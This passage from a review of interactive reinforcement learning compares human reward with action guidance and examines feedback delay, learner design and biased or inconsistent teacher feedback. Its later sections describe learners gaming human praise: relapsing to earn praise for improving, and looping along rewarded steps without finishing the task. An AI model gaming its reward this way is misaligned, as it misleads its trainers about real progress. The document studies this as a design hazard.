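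The example assumes that teachers answer equally often at every step, that every answer is exactly one step late, and that each of the learner's choices is independent of the last. Real answers vary in delay, and the score for reward would be higher if some arrived on time. The learner's habits could lower it. If the learner never took the same action twice in a row, a late yes would always be wrong and a late no would be right half of the time, so the perfect judge would score only 33%.

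The account also predicts how the accuracy of late feedback changes as the learner improves. If the learner picks the best action with probability p, a perfect judge who answers one step late is right with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Chance that the learner picks the best action | Accuracy of late reward | Accuracy of late guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (random) | 56% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% |
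| 70% | 58% | 95% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% |
| 97% (fully trained, with 5% random choices) | 94% | 95% |

Delay should therefore do most harm early in training, when the learner most needs correction, and almost none once it has settled.

The guidance group's errors fit this account. Bignold and colleagues mapped accuracy across the car's positions and velocities, and guidance was least accurate in the middle of the map, where the best direction changes. They found no obvious pattern in the reward group and count this as support for the account too, but some 60 judgements spread over 400 possible situations could hardly have shown one.

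Their second explanation is that guidance takes less work. A student who knows the solution can guide by a simple rule, pressing the key for the direction the car is already moving. A student giving reward has to apply the same rule and also check which action the learner has chosen. The extra step could cause real errors of judgement as well as delays. The five-minute briefing, which supplied the rule, may also have helped the guidance group more.

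Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations without recruiting new participants, by moving every recorded answer back one step and scoring it again. If delay is the cause, accuracy should rise steeply for reward and only slightly for guidance. If students misjudged the actions because they had too much to watch, moving the answers would help much less. A designer who already has a reward interface can run the same check on its logs, and might find that correcting the timing takes less work than replacing the interface.

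### Faster steps and other games

Delay cannot be the only reason guidance tends to do better, judging by a series of small studies in a master's thesis. Kircher (2019), in *Learning from Human Feedback*, compared TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's reward, with a similar algorithm that learns to predict which action the teacher would advise. His software allowed for delay by applying each judgement to everything the learner had done between 0.2 and 0.9 seconds earlier. In his version of Mountain Car a step took 0.068 seconds, so each judgement covered about ten steps.

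Five men in their twenties taught the car three times with each method, each time for seven attempts of up to 200 steps. Kircher then tested the trained learners without a teacher. Those trained with guidance reached the flag in 90% of tests, and those trained with reward in 18%. The men gave nearly the same number of inputs with both methods. All five thought guidance had worked better, and four found it easier to give.

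Most of this gap disappeared when Kircher changed how the learner represented situations and actions, which made it less sensitive to bad input. In the first study, a few mistaken judgements had often left the car stuck accelerating in one direction, and one man remarked that the other direction no longer appeared. With the new learner and five new people, the success rate rose to 72% with reward and fell to 75% with guidance, perhaps because the new representation captured the guided behaviour less well. Preferences also became more even, with two people preferring reward, two preferring guidance and one undecided. A poor result with reward may therefore be due to the learner rather than the teachers.

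The statistics are weaker than they look because each study had only five people. Kircher reports p = 0.0008 for the advantage of guidance during training in the first study, but he treated the fifteen pairs of training runs as independent. Each man contributed three of those pairs. If each person counts once, the lowest possible p-value on this test is 0.06.

The second study also gives reason to doubt that the amount of input shows how engaged a teacher is. Teachers giving reward cut back as the car improved, while those giving guidance did not clearly reduce their input. Teachers ended training early in five runs with reward and two with guidance. Kircher suggests that some teachers giving guidance paid less attention to what the car was doing, since a person can name the right direction without noticing that the learner has already chosen it. In the first study, too, most people kept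 guiding after the car had learned the task. The same habit may partly explain why the guidance group in Bignold and colleagues' study used a higher share of its opportunities, so the difference may not mean that those students were more interested in teaching.

Kircher's third comparison largely removed the problem of delay. A taxi had to collect three passengers on a grid and deliver them while avoiding fires. Before each move, an arrow showed where the taxi intended to go, and the teacher had 0.8 or 1.2 seconds to judge the plan or name a different direction. Five people taught with each method, using at most 20 inputs per attempt. At the slower speed, taxis learning from reward delivered all the passengers in an average of 1.8 out of 12 attempts. Taxis learning from guidance averaged 7.2 successes in 7.6 attempts. They made fewer attempts because people stopped once the taxi seemed to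 have learned. The guided taxis also did better when Kircher tested them without a teacher, so they had learned from the guidance and not just followed it.

This is probably because one instruction conveys more information than one judgement. Kircher points out that a teacher giving reward can, with bad luck, have to reject every wrong action before the agent tries the right one. This is an especially large disadvantage when the teacher is limited to 20 inputs.

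### Suggesting or rating actions on a real robot

Kircher later worked on a larger study with a robot arm. In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (2020), Koert, Kircher and colleagues asked 20 people, 11 of whom had never interacted with a robot, to teach the arm to finish a cocktail by pouring lemon juice and sugar into a bowl. The robot had seven actions, such as going to the shelf, grasping an ingredient and pouring. It showed each planned action on a touch screen before carrying it out.

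Each participant used two versions of the interface, in random order, making ten attempts with each. In the suggesting version, people had ten seconds to veto the robot's planned action or choose another. In the rating version, they had five seconds to veto the planned action and, after the robot acted, ten seconds to rate the action as good or bad. The comparison is not purely between guidance and reward, because people could also steer the robot in the rating version by vetoing its plan.

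In the version with ratings, many people rejected one plan after another until the robot proposed the action they wanted, and then rated that action as good. This may explain why the robot learned about equally fast in both versions. The median number of attempts to reach 80% of the maximum score was 5 with suggestions and 5.5 with ratings, compared with 111 for a simulated robot learning alone. Nine people did better with suggestions, two did better with ratings, and six did equally well with both. The remaining three failed to reach 80% with at least one version. The difference between the versions was not significant.

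Steering the robot by vetoing its proposals was slow, however. The median session lasted 28 minutes with ratings and 17 minutes with suggestions, and all 20 people were faster with suggestions. Part of the difference came from the rating version's two waiting periods for every action. Koert and colleagues saw some people become bored and distracted when the session went slowly and they could only react to the robot's proposals.

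Eighteen of the 20 said they could communicate better with the suggesting version, and people also felt more in control with it. When asked which version they would choose in future, 11 picked suggestions, two picked ratings and six wanted a combination. One person said ratings had the advantage of requiring less active thinking.

Participants also used ratings to mean different things. Some used "bad" to criticise the robot's grip on an object even though it had chosen the correct action. One participant gave a "bad" whenever the robot's first proposal had been wrong, even if it then carried out the right action, and the robot learned noticeably worse as a result. Ten seconds was ample time to answer, so delay did not cause these errors. A suggestion is harder to misread because it names the action the person wants.

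### When guidance loses its advantage

In the Mountain Car experiment, the teachers knew the solution, had only two directions to choose from, and could rely on the best direction staying the same for many steps. The result is much less likely to carry over to a task that lacks any of these conditions.

Guidance loses its timing advantage if the best action changes quickly. If it changes every k steps, guidance that arrives one step late is right with probability 1 − 1/k. At k = 3 this is 67%, still above the 56% for late reward with a random learner. At k = 2 it falls to 50%, and when the best action changes at every step, late guidance is always wrong. Many games and driving tasks have stretches where the best action changes this quickly. A designer can slow the learner down, let the teacher give instructions several steps ahead, or use reward with a correction for delay.

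With more actions, people may guide later or less often, because finding the right key among eight takes longer than choosing between left and right. Late reward becomes nominally more accurate. If a learner picks randomly among eight actions, a perfect judge who answers one step late is right 78% of the time, mostly because "no" is nearly always correct. But those answers contain little information. A learner that tries the eight actions in random order makes 3.5 wrong attempts on average before it finds the right one, and one correct instruction would prevent them all. Guidance can therefore be worth more with many actions, provided that people have time to choose. The robot in the cocktail study had seven actions, and most people managed to make their suggestions within ten seconds.

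Some actions are too complex for anyone to name. Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, worked with a robot arm whose movements depended on 96 adjustable numbers. People cannot specify these numbers, but they can watch two movements and say which they prefer. One group could give only these preferences, and the other had six additional controls, including demonstrations, a speed setting and a button to mark a movement as an example to follow. The robot learned better with the additional controls, but because people had all six at once, the study does not show what any one of them would achieve alone. The button labelled "guidance" applied to a movement the robot had already made, so it was closer to strong praise than to an instruction about the next action.

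The most serious limitation of guidance is that teachers first need to know how to do the task, but in Kircher's studies reward did not work as a substitute for that skill. The studies include Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land gently using four actions. After a lot of practice, Kircher trained learners himself. With guidance they landed safely in 84% of tests, and with reward alone they never landed. A standard algorithm that had practised far longer without a teacher landed in 64%. Two people in their fifties then tried teaching without Kircher's practice, in a version that also let the learner use the game's own score. On their first attempt, neither could teach the task with either method. A week later, one of them produced a guided learner that landed in 44% of tests, while the best result with reward was 1%.

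Koert and colleagues tested this limitation more directly with a second task, in which the robot had to sort objects into two boxes by weight. The robot could measure the weights, but the same 20 people could see only the colours, which were irrelevant. They knew that the robot should pick up an object and carry it to a box, but not which box. The median number of attempts before the robot sorted perfectly was 12 with suggestions and 11 with ratings, and the difference was again not significant. Without a teacher, the median was 16.5.

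The robot had some protection against bad advice, which may have made the two results more similar. After seven attempts it began to rely more on its own experience and less on the person, and a few attempts later it stopped relying on the person entirely. The medians of 11 and 12 fall at about that point, so this schedule may have affected them as much as the teaching did. In simulations without the protection, random advice about the boxes hindered the robot. When the robot questioned people's suggestions, only eight of the 20 accepted its alternative every time.

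Not knowing the rule barely affected which interface people preferred. Sixteen of the 20 chose suggestions for future use, one chose ratings, and three wanted both. People gave somewhat less advice about the boxes in their second round, but some carried on as before even after noticing they did not understand the rule. A designer who asks pilot users which interface they prefer may therefore choose guidance even for a task where much of the guidance will be wrong. It is safer to check first whether people can name the best action in a sample of situations, and to give them an "I don't know" button, as Koert and colleagues did.

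### Why simulated teachers cannot settle the choice

Researchers often test algorithms on simulated teachers first because they are cheap, can give input indefinitely and are easy to compare. But these tests can't show whether real people respond as often and as accurately with reward as with guidance, which is what a designer choosing between the two most needs to know. The programmer decides how often the simulated teacher responds and how accurate it is, and usually gives both forms of input the same values.

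Kircher tested both simulated and real teachers, and the results show how misleading simulation can be. When simulated teachers judged or advised the Mountain Car learner at 5% of steps, the two methods performed almost identically. With real people, the success rates at the end of the first study were 90% and 18%. The simulation had not revealed that the car could get stuck in one direction, which Kircher attributes to simulated teachers never changing their strategy during training. In the taxi game, simulated reward was enough to teach the task in most cases, but real people giving reward seldom got all the passengers delivered.

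A simulation can be more realistic, but only with data from real teachers. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) lists seven human characteristics to consider: accuracy, availability, delay, knowledge of the task, preconceptions about the learner, goals that drift over time, and a tendency towards praise or criticism. It also recommends that simulated teachers vary as people do, including the occasional unlikely action, instead of all behaving like the average person.

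Even a simulation built from measurements may not transfer to another task. A programmer who copied the results of the Mountain Car experiment might create a reward teacher that is right about half the time. If delay caused most of the errors, that figure applies only to a learner with three actions, half-second steps and little training. The simulated teacher should become more accurate as the learner's behavior settles and less accurate if the steps get faster. To reproduce these changes, the programmer has to simulate the delay rather than use a fixed error rate.

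Simulation is more useful after a short pilot with real people. Once a designer has measured how quickly, how often and how accurately a few teachers respond with each form of input, the designer can simulate teachers to test how much those differences matter over hundreds of training runs. The simulations can also test whether a more robust learner would make the choice between reward and guidance less important, as it did in Kircher's second study.

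## Making the learner respond in ways teachers find useful

Unlike simulated teachers, some of the people who taught Suay's robot stopped giving rewards when they saw no improvement, so the way a learner reacts can affect how much input it gets. Students in the Mountain Car study rated the guided car higher for following their advice, but Bignold and colleagues had too few participants to be sure of the difference. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) designed a learner around what they expected teachers to like, and then had 24 people train it.

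### A push that wears off

The name refers to Newton's first law of motion, by which an object keeps moving in the same way until a force acts on it. An instruction such as "right" works like a push. The learner keeps going right for a set number of steps, S, and then returns to choosing for itself. At every step it follows this routine:

1. It listens for an instruction. If it hears one, it stores it for the current situation and deletes any earlier instruction stored there.
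2. If the latest instruction still has steps left to run, the learner obeys it. It also stores the instruction for each new situation it passes through, unless that situation already has one.
3. If no instruction is running but the situation has a stored one, the learner follows that.
4. Otherwise it chooses by its own estimates, using a version of Q-learning that also tracks how uncertain each value is.
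5. It updates those estimates with the reward from the environment.

The test task was Radiation World, a game where the learner must find an injured person and take them to the exit without entering a radioactive area. With S set to 5, the learner finished in 10 steps on its first attempt with only two simulated instructions, "down" and "right". With S set to 1, a teacher would have to say each word five times.

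The designer chooses S by multiplying the number of seconds an instruction should last by the number of steps the learner takes per second. Krening and Feigh suggest starting with two to eight seconds. At two steps per second, a four-second instruction lasts eight steps. If each action takes a while, such as walking to a door, a smaller S may work better.

A stored instruction always overrides what the learner has found out for itself, because Krening and Feigh wanted people to be able to choose how the task is done. For example, the 10-step route earns 102 points but runs beside the radiation. With four instructions, a teacher can make the learner take a safer 12-step route that earns 100. This learner keeps to the safer route, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner might eventually abandon it for the extra two points, and its teacher might conclude that it had ignored the instructions.

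It also keeps mistakes. When a simulated teacher gave advice at 20% of steps, learners with S set to 5 did better at first than those with S set to 1, but worse later, because they had carried instructions over into squares next to walls and kept walking into the walls. Krening and Feigh attribute this to the simulation, since a person who saw it would quickly step in, which is reasonable as long as the person is still watching.

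The published procedure also leaves some corrections incomplete. A new instruction replaces the old one only in the square where the teacher gives it. In later squares that already have an instruction, the learner follows the new one once but keeps the old one for the next attempt. A designer could avoid this by having the new instruction replace the old one in every square where the learner follows it.

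### Training both kinds of learner by voice

In the user study, Krening and Feigh compared this learner with one that used policy shaping, the method that treats a judgement as evidence about which action is right. They tried to recruit people without technical backgrounds, and the participants, aged 18 to 62, included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran.

Each person trained both learners by voice, in random order. They could praise or criticise the policy-shaping learner in their own words, and software classified each remark as positive or negative. They could say only "up", "down", "left" and "right" to the other learner. They stopped when the learner did what they wanted or when they had had enough, and then rated the experience from 0 to 10.

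| Measure | Better result | p |
|---|---|---|
| How immediately the learner responded (rated) | Newtonian Action Advice | 0.000002 |
| How clearly it used the input (rated) | Newtonian Action Advice | 0.00001 |
| Intelligence (rated) | Newtonian Action Advice | 0.0001 |
| Frustration (rated) | Newtonian Action Advice | 0.005 |
| Performance (rated) | Newtonian Action Advice | 0.035 |
| Reward earned | Newtonian Action Advice | 0.0000003 |
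| Training time | Newtonian Action Advice | 0.0008 |
| Steps per attempt | Newtonian Action Advice | 0.004 |
| Number of inputs | No clear difference | 0.26 |

These results are much stronger than those from Mountain Car, partly because each person tried both learners. All of them except the rating of performance remain significant after a correction for nine tests.

The difference in reward is harder to interpret. A learner that obeys every instruction earns points whenever its teacher steers it well, and Krening and Feigh describe no test in which the learners ran without their teachers. Krening and Feigh also argue that the two learners took equal effort to train because people gave a similar number of inputs, but a count of inputs doesn't measure how hard each one was to think of. Training was also shorter with Newtonian Action Advice, so people probably gave input at a faster rate.

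In *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, Feigh and Krening report that participants called a learner intelligent if it did what they told it, learned quickly and needed little input. Participants said they were frustrated when they felt powerless or did not understand the learner's choices. One person giving critique felt "powerless to direct future actions", especially in keeping the learner out of the radioactive pit. Another wanted to give the policy-shaping learner more complex advice, even though it was the one that accepted any wording. According to Georgia Tech's *How Will People Teach Robots in the Future?*, people were drawn to action advice because they could see the learner adjusting in real time.

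The formula for policy shaping shows why critique can seem to have no effect. Suppose the learner has four equally likely directions, exactly one of them is best, and it assumes that 80% of labels are correct. After one "good", the probability that the praised direction is best rises from 25% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 3 × 0.2), or 57%. So when the learner is next in that square, it has a 43% chance of choosing a different direction. The teacher also sees no effect until the learner returns to that square, which may not happen until the next attempt. With Newtonian Action Advice, the learner moves as soon as it hears the instruction and does the same on every later visit.

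### Whether the form of input or the algorithm made the difference

Krening and Feigh's first study changed both the kind of input teachers gave and how the learner responded to it, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. One kind of input concerned past actions and the other concerned future ones. The learners also differed in how reliably they obeyed, how long an input affected them and whether experience could override it. The speech processing differed too, since recognising four fixed words is easier than classifying free criticism with software trained on film reviews.

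In their simulations, Krening and Feigh converted one set of instructions into critique for the policy-shaping learner, which then learned more slowly with input at 98% of steps than the other learner did with input at 20%. The gap therefore doesn't depend on how people behave, but it could still come from either the input or the algorithm. Separating the two would require at least one more learner, such as one that treats "left" only as evidence, or one that stops and tries another direction whenever it receives "no".

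A second experiment by Feigh and Krening kept the teachers' input the same and changed only how the agent responded. Another 24 people without machine-learning experience used the same four spoken words to train four Q-learners, often for about four minutes each. The standard learner obeyed immediately and kept going for five steps. One variant obeyed for a single step, and another followed advice only some of the time. The last waited two seconds before obeying for five steps.

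People found the standard learner the least frustrating and the delayed one the most. They also rated the delayed learner worst for immediacy, transparency and intelligence. The standard learner earned more reward than the delayed or unreliable one, in less time and with less input.

Guidance can therefore be frustrating if the learner responds badly. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that action advice is less frustrating because it takes effect immediately, but whether it does depends on the learner. The algorithm probably explains much of the advantage in the first study. Feigh and Krening also recommend instructions about the future over judgements of the past, but they did not test this in the second experiment, so how much the form of input adds is still unknown.

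They also observe that "People perform worse using the algorithm variation they like the least," but dislike may not be the cause. A learner that waits two seconds and then moves five steps can easily miss a turning, which would both lower the score and annoy the teacher.

### When the teacher cannot see the whole task

In Radiation World, teachers could see the whole map and usually knew the best route. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the same preferences held when people had to work out the route as they went. The learner had to find a character in a Minecraft maze. Teachers saw the view from inside the maze and an overhead view with part of the maze hidden, and they gave directions with the arrow keys.

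The first experiment had 24 participants and no penalties. The second had 30 participants, and its maze contained water that ended the attempt and deducted points. All participants in both experiments were new to machine learning. Each person trained four learners. One obeyed for one step, one for five steps, one with a probability of 60%, and one for one step after a two-second delay.

| Response | Earlier study, whole map visible | Maze without water | Maze with water |
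|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys only some of the time | More frustrating than the five-step learner | Worst ratings | Worst ratings |
| Obeys after two seconds | Most frustrating | Similar ratings to the prompt learners | Least frustrating |
| Obeys for five steps | Best ratings overall | Clearest use of advice | Clearest use of advice |

The finding about reliability held, and the learner that ignored some advice also earned less reward than the others in both mazes. When people explained what had frustrated them, they most often mentioned whether the learner followed their advice (67% in the first experiment and 50% in the second). Response speed was mentioned by 33% and 47%.

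The earlier finding about delay did not hold here, and Srivastava and colleagues recommend adding a short delay in tasks like this so that teachers have time to decide. The evidence for this recommendation is weak. In the earlier study, the delayed learner moved five steps once it obeyed, while here it moved only one, so a badly timed instruction did less harm. Teachers also used keys instead of speech. Either change might have made the delay more tolerable, whether or not teachers could see the whole map.

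The delay also came after the teacher had pressed a key, too late to help with that decision, whereas the pause in Sophie's Kitchen came before each action, when players could still use it. The delayed learner did about as well as the one-step learner in the dry maze, but it did worse in the maze with water and took much longer to train. These ratings are somewhat reassuring for a designer whose robot has an unavoidable lag, but they are a poor reason to add one on purpose.

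Opinions about the five-step push were mixed. People rated the one-step learner the most intelligent in the dry maze, and it earned the most reward in both mazes. The five-step learner needed the least advice in the maze with water but didn't reduce the amount needed in the dry one, perhaps because people kept interrupting it to change direction. The five-step learner also used Newtonian Action Advice, while the other three used a neural network with a different rule for handling advice, so they differed in more than the length of the push.

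### How much precision to ask for

Teachers may also find a learner easier to work with if it accepts imprecise input. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a robot arm that touches people during care, such as when washing someone in bed. The robot has to learn how much force the person will tolerate on each part of the body.

Eleven people aged 21 to 28, none with limited mobility, tried two ways to give feedback while a robot arm pressed against their arm or abdomen. One was to describe the problem, as in "I feel slightly uncomfortable around my abdomen". The other was to state how much the force should change in newtons. A hidden operator did part of the system's work. Ten of the 11 preferred to describe the problem, and participants rated this less mentally demanding, less hurried and less irritating than giving a number.

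Few people know what a newton feels like, so newtons were a fairly weak baseline. A slider or a choice between "a bit less" and "much less" might have worked as well as descriptions. The full system converts each description into a similar choice by identifying the body part and picking a large or small decrease or increase. For example, "My stomach hurts a bit" becomes a small decrease at the abdomen. Madan and colleagues accept some loss of precision to make feedback easier, but they did not measure how accurately either method conveyed what people wanted.

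The system also reacts quickly to a complaint but learns from it more slowly. The robot first moves to a safe position, then works out a better policy in simulation, which took 52 seconds on average. In a separate trial, seven of eight people preferred this robot to one that followed a fixed rule. The trial did not isolate the effect of the pause, but it suggests that people may accept slow learning if the robot deals with the immediate problem first.

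*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021) compared four ways of teaching: showing, categorising, sorting and evaluating. In a user study with two tasks, evaluating was the most mentally demanding and the least usable, while showing and categorising were the easiest. This is some evidence that the form of input affects effort, but it doesn't show how hard a yes/no button is to use, because pressing one could count as evaluating or categorising.

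Another study seems to favour reward, but its participants were programmers who wrote a reward function in advance. In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) had 48 computer science students and three experts design learners, and concluded that reward shaping was the most natural method for most of them. In a game where two predators chase a prey, for instance, most students wrote code that rewarded a predator for every move towards the prey.

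Such a function applies the same rule at every step, without delay or fatigue, and its designer can test and rewrite it before anyone uses the learner, whereas a live teacher has to judge each action as it happens. Rosenfeld and colleagues make the same distinction and leave live feedback from people who cannot program to future work. Their result therefore cannot show that ordinary teachers would find giving reward natural.

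Even for programmers, the conclusion rests on only some of the 51 participants. Sixteen students worked on a football game for which the researchers supplied the reward shaping. Another 16 worked on a version of the video game Super Mario and thought a different method was more suitable, one in which the designer specifies which situations and actions are similar. That leaves the 16 students who worked on the predator game and the three experts, who did not all prefer reward shaping on its own.

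### Satisfied teachers and accurate teachers

None of these studies checked individual inputs against a correct answer, so they cannot show whether a more satisfying learner makes its teachers more accurate. Several measured both teachers' satisfaction and the learner's performance. The two rose together in both of Krening and Feigh's experiments, but in the maze with water, the least frustrating learner took longer to train and performed worse than the one-step learner.

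The programmers' opinions were an even poorer guide. In the predator game, students rated the suitability of reward shaping at 7.1 out of 10 and that of a method that groups similar situations at 7.3. Yet learners with reward shaping took an average of 45 turns to catch the prey during training, compared with 132 for the other method. In Super Mario, the students' favourite method scored 8.3 for suitability, but 13 of the 16 learners they built with it were flawed.

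The Mountain Car experiment did measure accuracy, and both the accuracy scores and the teachers' ratings favoured guidance. However, teachers' preference for guidance may not show that their guidance is accurate, because most people still preferred to give suggestions to Koert and colleagues' cocktail robot when they did not know the rule for the task.

Teachers like a learner that obeys them, but obedience also makes their mistakes do more harm. In the four-direction example, one mistaken "good" gives the policy-shaping learner a 57% chance of repeating a bad action, which later labels or its own experience can reduce. The Newtonian learner, after one mistaken instruction, repeats the action every time until someone corrects it, and the push can carry the mistake into the next four squares.

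Ignoring advice at random is a bad safeguard, since people disliked it in every version of the experiment. A learner could instead obey at once but ask about an instruction when its own experience strongly contradicts it. The cocktail robot questioned advice in this way, but most people did not always accept its alternative. None of these experiments tested whether people find a learner less frustrating when it explains its disagreement than when it silently does something else.

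## Recognising and correcting inconsistent feedback

A teacher who knows the task can still give different feedback for the same behaviour, and these differences affect a learner more the more closely it follows its teacher. Some feedback only looks inconsistent, either because it arrives late and is credited to the wrong action or because the teacher meant praise as a hint about the next step. A designer should rule out these two causes first. Real inconsistency has several sources, most of which a designer can recognise in the log.

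### More approval than the learner has earned

In the Mountain Car experiment, 66% of the reward group's judgements were positive. Bignold and colleagues report individual shares between 57% and 100%, so every student in the group approved more often than they disapproved. The individual shares are unreliable because students gave only about six judgements each (four approvals out of seven is 57%), but the overall tendency to approve fits the positive bias that Thomaz and Breazeal had found in Sophie's Kitchen.

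To see what such a bias could cost, suppose a teacher says yes with probability q whatever the learner does, and the learner picks the best action with probability p. The teacher is right when a yes meets a good action or a no meets a bad one, so accuracy is

q·p + (1 − q)(1 − p)

An untrained learner choosing among three actions, one of them best, picks the best one a third of the time (p = 1/3). If the teacher says yes 66% of the time regardless of the action (q = 0.66), the feedback is correct about 45% of the time (0.22 + 0.23). That is less accurate than tossing a coin (50%) and much less accurate than always saying no (67%).

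| Share of "yes" answers, given regardless of behaviour | Learner picks the best action 33% of the time | 66% of the time | 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 66% | 45% | 55% | 63% |
| 100% | 33% | 66% | 90% |

The bias does most harm at the start of training, when the learner most often deserves a no.

How often the learner deserves approval is a better benchmark for bias than the 50% that Bignold and colleagues use. If a learner picks the best action 66% of the time, a teacher who judges every action correctly will give positive feedback 66% of the time. The Mountain Car learner was probably closer to random, so its teachers seem to have been generous, but their judgements may still have been correct. A teacher who never misjudged an action, but commented on every good one and only a quarter of the bad ones, would give a random learner positive feedback two-thirds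 of the time. All of that teacher's feedback would be correct, but the learner would not hear about most of its mistakes. Bignold and colleagues lean towards this explanation, since they conclude that people are more likely to comment on actions they consider correct.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) provides some support for requiring teachers to respond to every action. In its first experiment, 39 people had to respond to each of 24 actions by virtual dogs, so nobody could stay silent about a mistake. The average response was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, which shows no lean towards praise. Still, some of these people rewarded steps in the wrong direction, and people in other studies have answered prompts mostly with praise, so requiring responses may not be enough.

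A designer can separate wrong approval from selective silence by mixing in a few recorded actions whose quality is known, and counting how often the teacher approves of the good ones and of the bad ones. These two rates can also be used to correct how the feedback is interpreted. Suppose a teacher approves of 90% of good actions and 50% of bad ones, and that good and bad actions are equally likely. After a yes, the probability that the action is good is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. After a no, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. The Advise algorithm uses a single accuracy figure for both answers, which for this teacher would be 70%, so it would put the probabilities at 70% and 30%, giving too much weight to praise and too little to criticism.

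Teachers sometimes praise an agent only to encourage it. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore gave players of a later version of Sophie's Kitchen a separate button for encouragement, which kept this praise out of the reward channel. The button only helps when teachers know that their praise is encouragement, so it doesn't prevent them from rewarding a bad action that they mistake for a good one.

### Rewards that mean "better than before"

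People may also judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with online workers who trained a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without stepping on green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog took an unnecessarily long way round, and a "good" dog took the shortest clean route. The researchers told each person which kind of dog they had and showed them examples. After every step, the person moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels that ran from an electric shock to treats.

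Each dog kept to its usual route for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the long route, whatever it had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues then compared the teachers' responses to the first step of that round, which was the same for everyone.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean response to the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
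| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

On average, people rewarded steps that were improvements and punished those that were not. Responses after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other two groups, which did not differ from each other.

This way of judging makes sense to a teacher, but it causes problems for a learner that treats each reward as a fixed score for an action. Suppose a dog can take three routes, worth 0, 5 and 10 points in the long run, and the teacher's feedback is the value of the route it takes minus the value of its usual route.

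| Dog's usual route | Response to the worst route (0) | Response to the middling route (5) | Response to the best route (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middling | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middling route earns +5, 0 or −5 depending on when the dog takes it. A learner that averages these responses gets a score the teacher never intended. The teacher also praises the best route less once it becomes a habit, so the learner's stored score for it falls. If that score drops below an old score for the middling route, the learner goes back to a route it had rightly given up.

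A learner that adds up its rewards can also relapse, receive negative feedback, and then collect praise for improving again. If the praise is larger than the negative feedback, which teachers' bias towards positive feedback makes likely, repeating this cycle earns more reward than doing the task properly.

In reinforcement learning, the difference between the value of an action and the value of the learner's current behaviour has a name, the advantage:

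A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the long-run reward the learner can expect from situation s if it carries on as usual. MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on the idea that a teacher's feedback estimates this difference. COACH keeps no score for each action. It uses the feedback f directly to change the numbers θ that control the policy π:

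Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The term ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. The learner takes some actions more often than others, and so adjusts them more often. Dividing by π(s, a), the action's current probability, compensates for this.

Suppose a learner keeps one number for each of two actions, converts the numbers into probabilities with a softmax, and starts at 50% for each action. With a learning rate α of 1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of the chosen action to 73%. If the teacher later gives the same action only 0.2 because it is no longer new, its probability still rises, to 75%. If the teacher gives no feedback, the probability stays the same. In TAMER, the second reward would lower the action's predicted reward from 1 towards 0.2, making the action look worse.

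MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They used TAMER to teach a small wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a ball, with many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed. They then gave it one reward for staying, and it drove forward. That reward was much smaller than the earlier total, so it had lowered the prediction for staying below the one for driving.

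The mathematics behind COACH also holds when feedback is positively biased, provided the teacher adds the same amount for every action in a given situation. The effects of this added amount cancel out on average, but extra praise given mainly to bad actions does not cancel out.

The evidence for COACH is weaker than the evidence for the problem it addresses. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, and only the three simpler ones with TAMER. But the only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. The feedback in the dog experiment doesn't match the advantage exactly either. A dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet people gave the "alright" dog −18.3 for doing so. The dog's behaviour was programmed in advance, so it had ignored two rounds of feedback, which may have annoyed them.

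Feedback of this kind also requires the teacher to know how well the learner is currently doing. In a study by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained a dog that improved over several simulated days. Their ratings of its ability closely tracked its true ability (average correlation 0.95), but their ratings of its improvement since the day before were much less precise (0.44).

Inconsistent feedback typically appears in a log as a reward that shrinks for the same action in the same situation as that action becomes routine. Tiredness can also cause this pattern. A teacher who has only stopped praising routine behaviour will still respond when the learner makes a new mistake, but a tired teacher may not. If the learner makes no new mistakes, the designer can insert one.

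### Rewards as messages

Neither TAMER nor COACH treats human feedback as a quantity to maximise. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had already questioned whether people give the kind of reward that ordinary reinforcement learning expects. Ho and colleagues tested this more directly by looking for loops.

In one study, a virtual dog had to follow a four-step path to a house without entering the garden. A teacher who uses praise to show which steps are right will praise each step along the path. A dog that maximises total praise can then step back and forth forever without entering the house. A teacher who expected the dog to maximise praise would praise it only at the house, or punish backward steps enough that the loop gave no net reward.

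In the first experiment, 36 of the 39 people gave feedback that created at least one loop with a net positive reward, which the dog could repeat for gain. Ho and colleagues had asked participants which combinations of treats, praise, scolding and shocks a dog would accept, so the count did not depend on the researchers' judgement of how many treats make up for a shock. In one loop, the dog walked most of the path, cut back through the garden and started again. It earned an average of 1.2 points per round, on a scale where a treat was worth 1.

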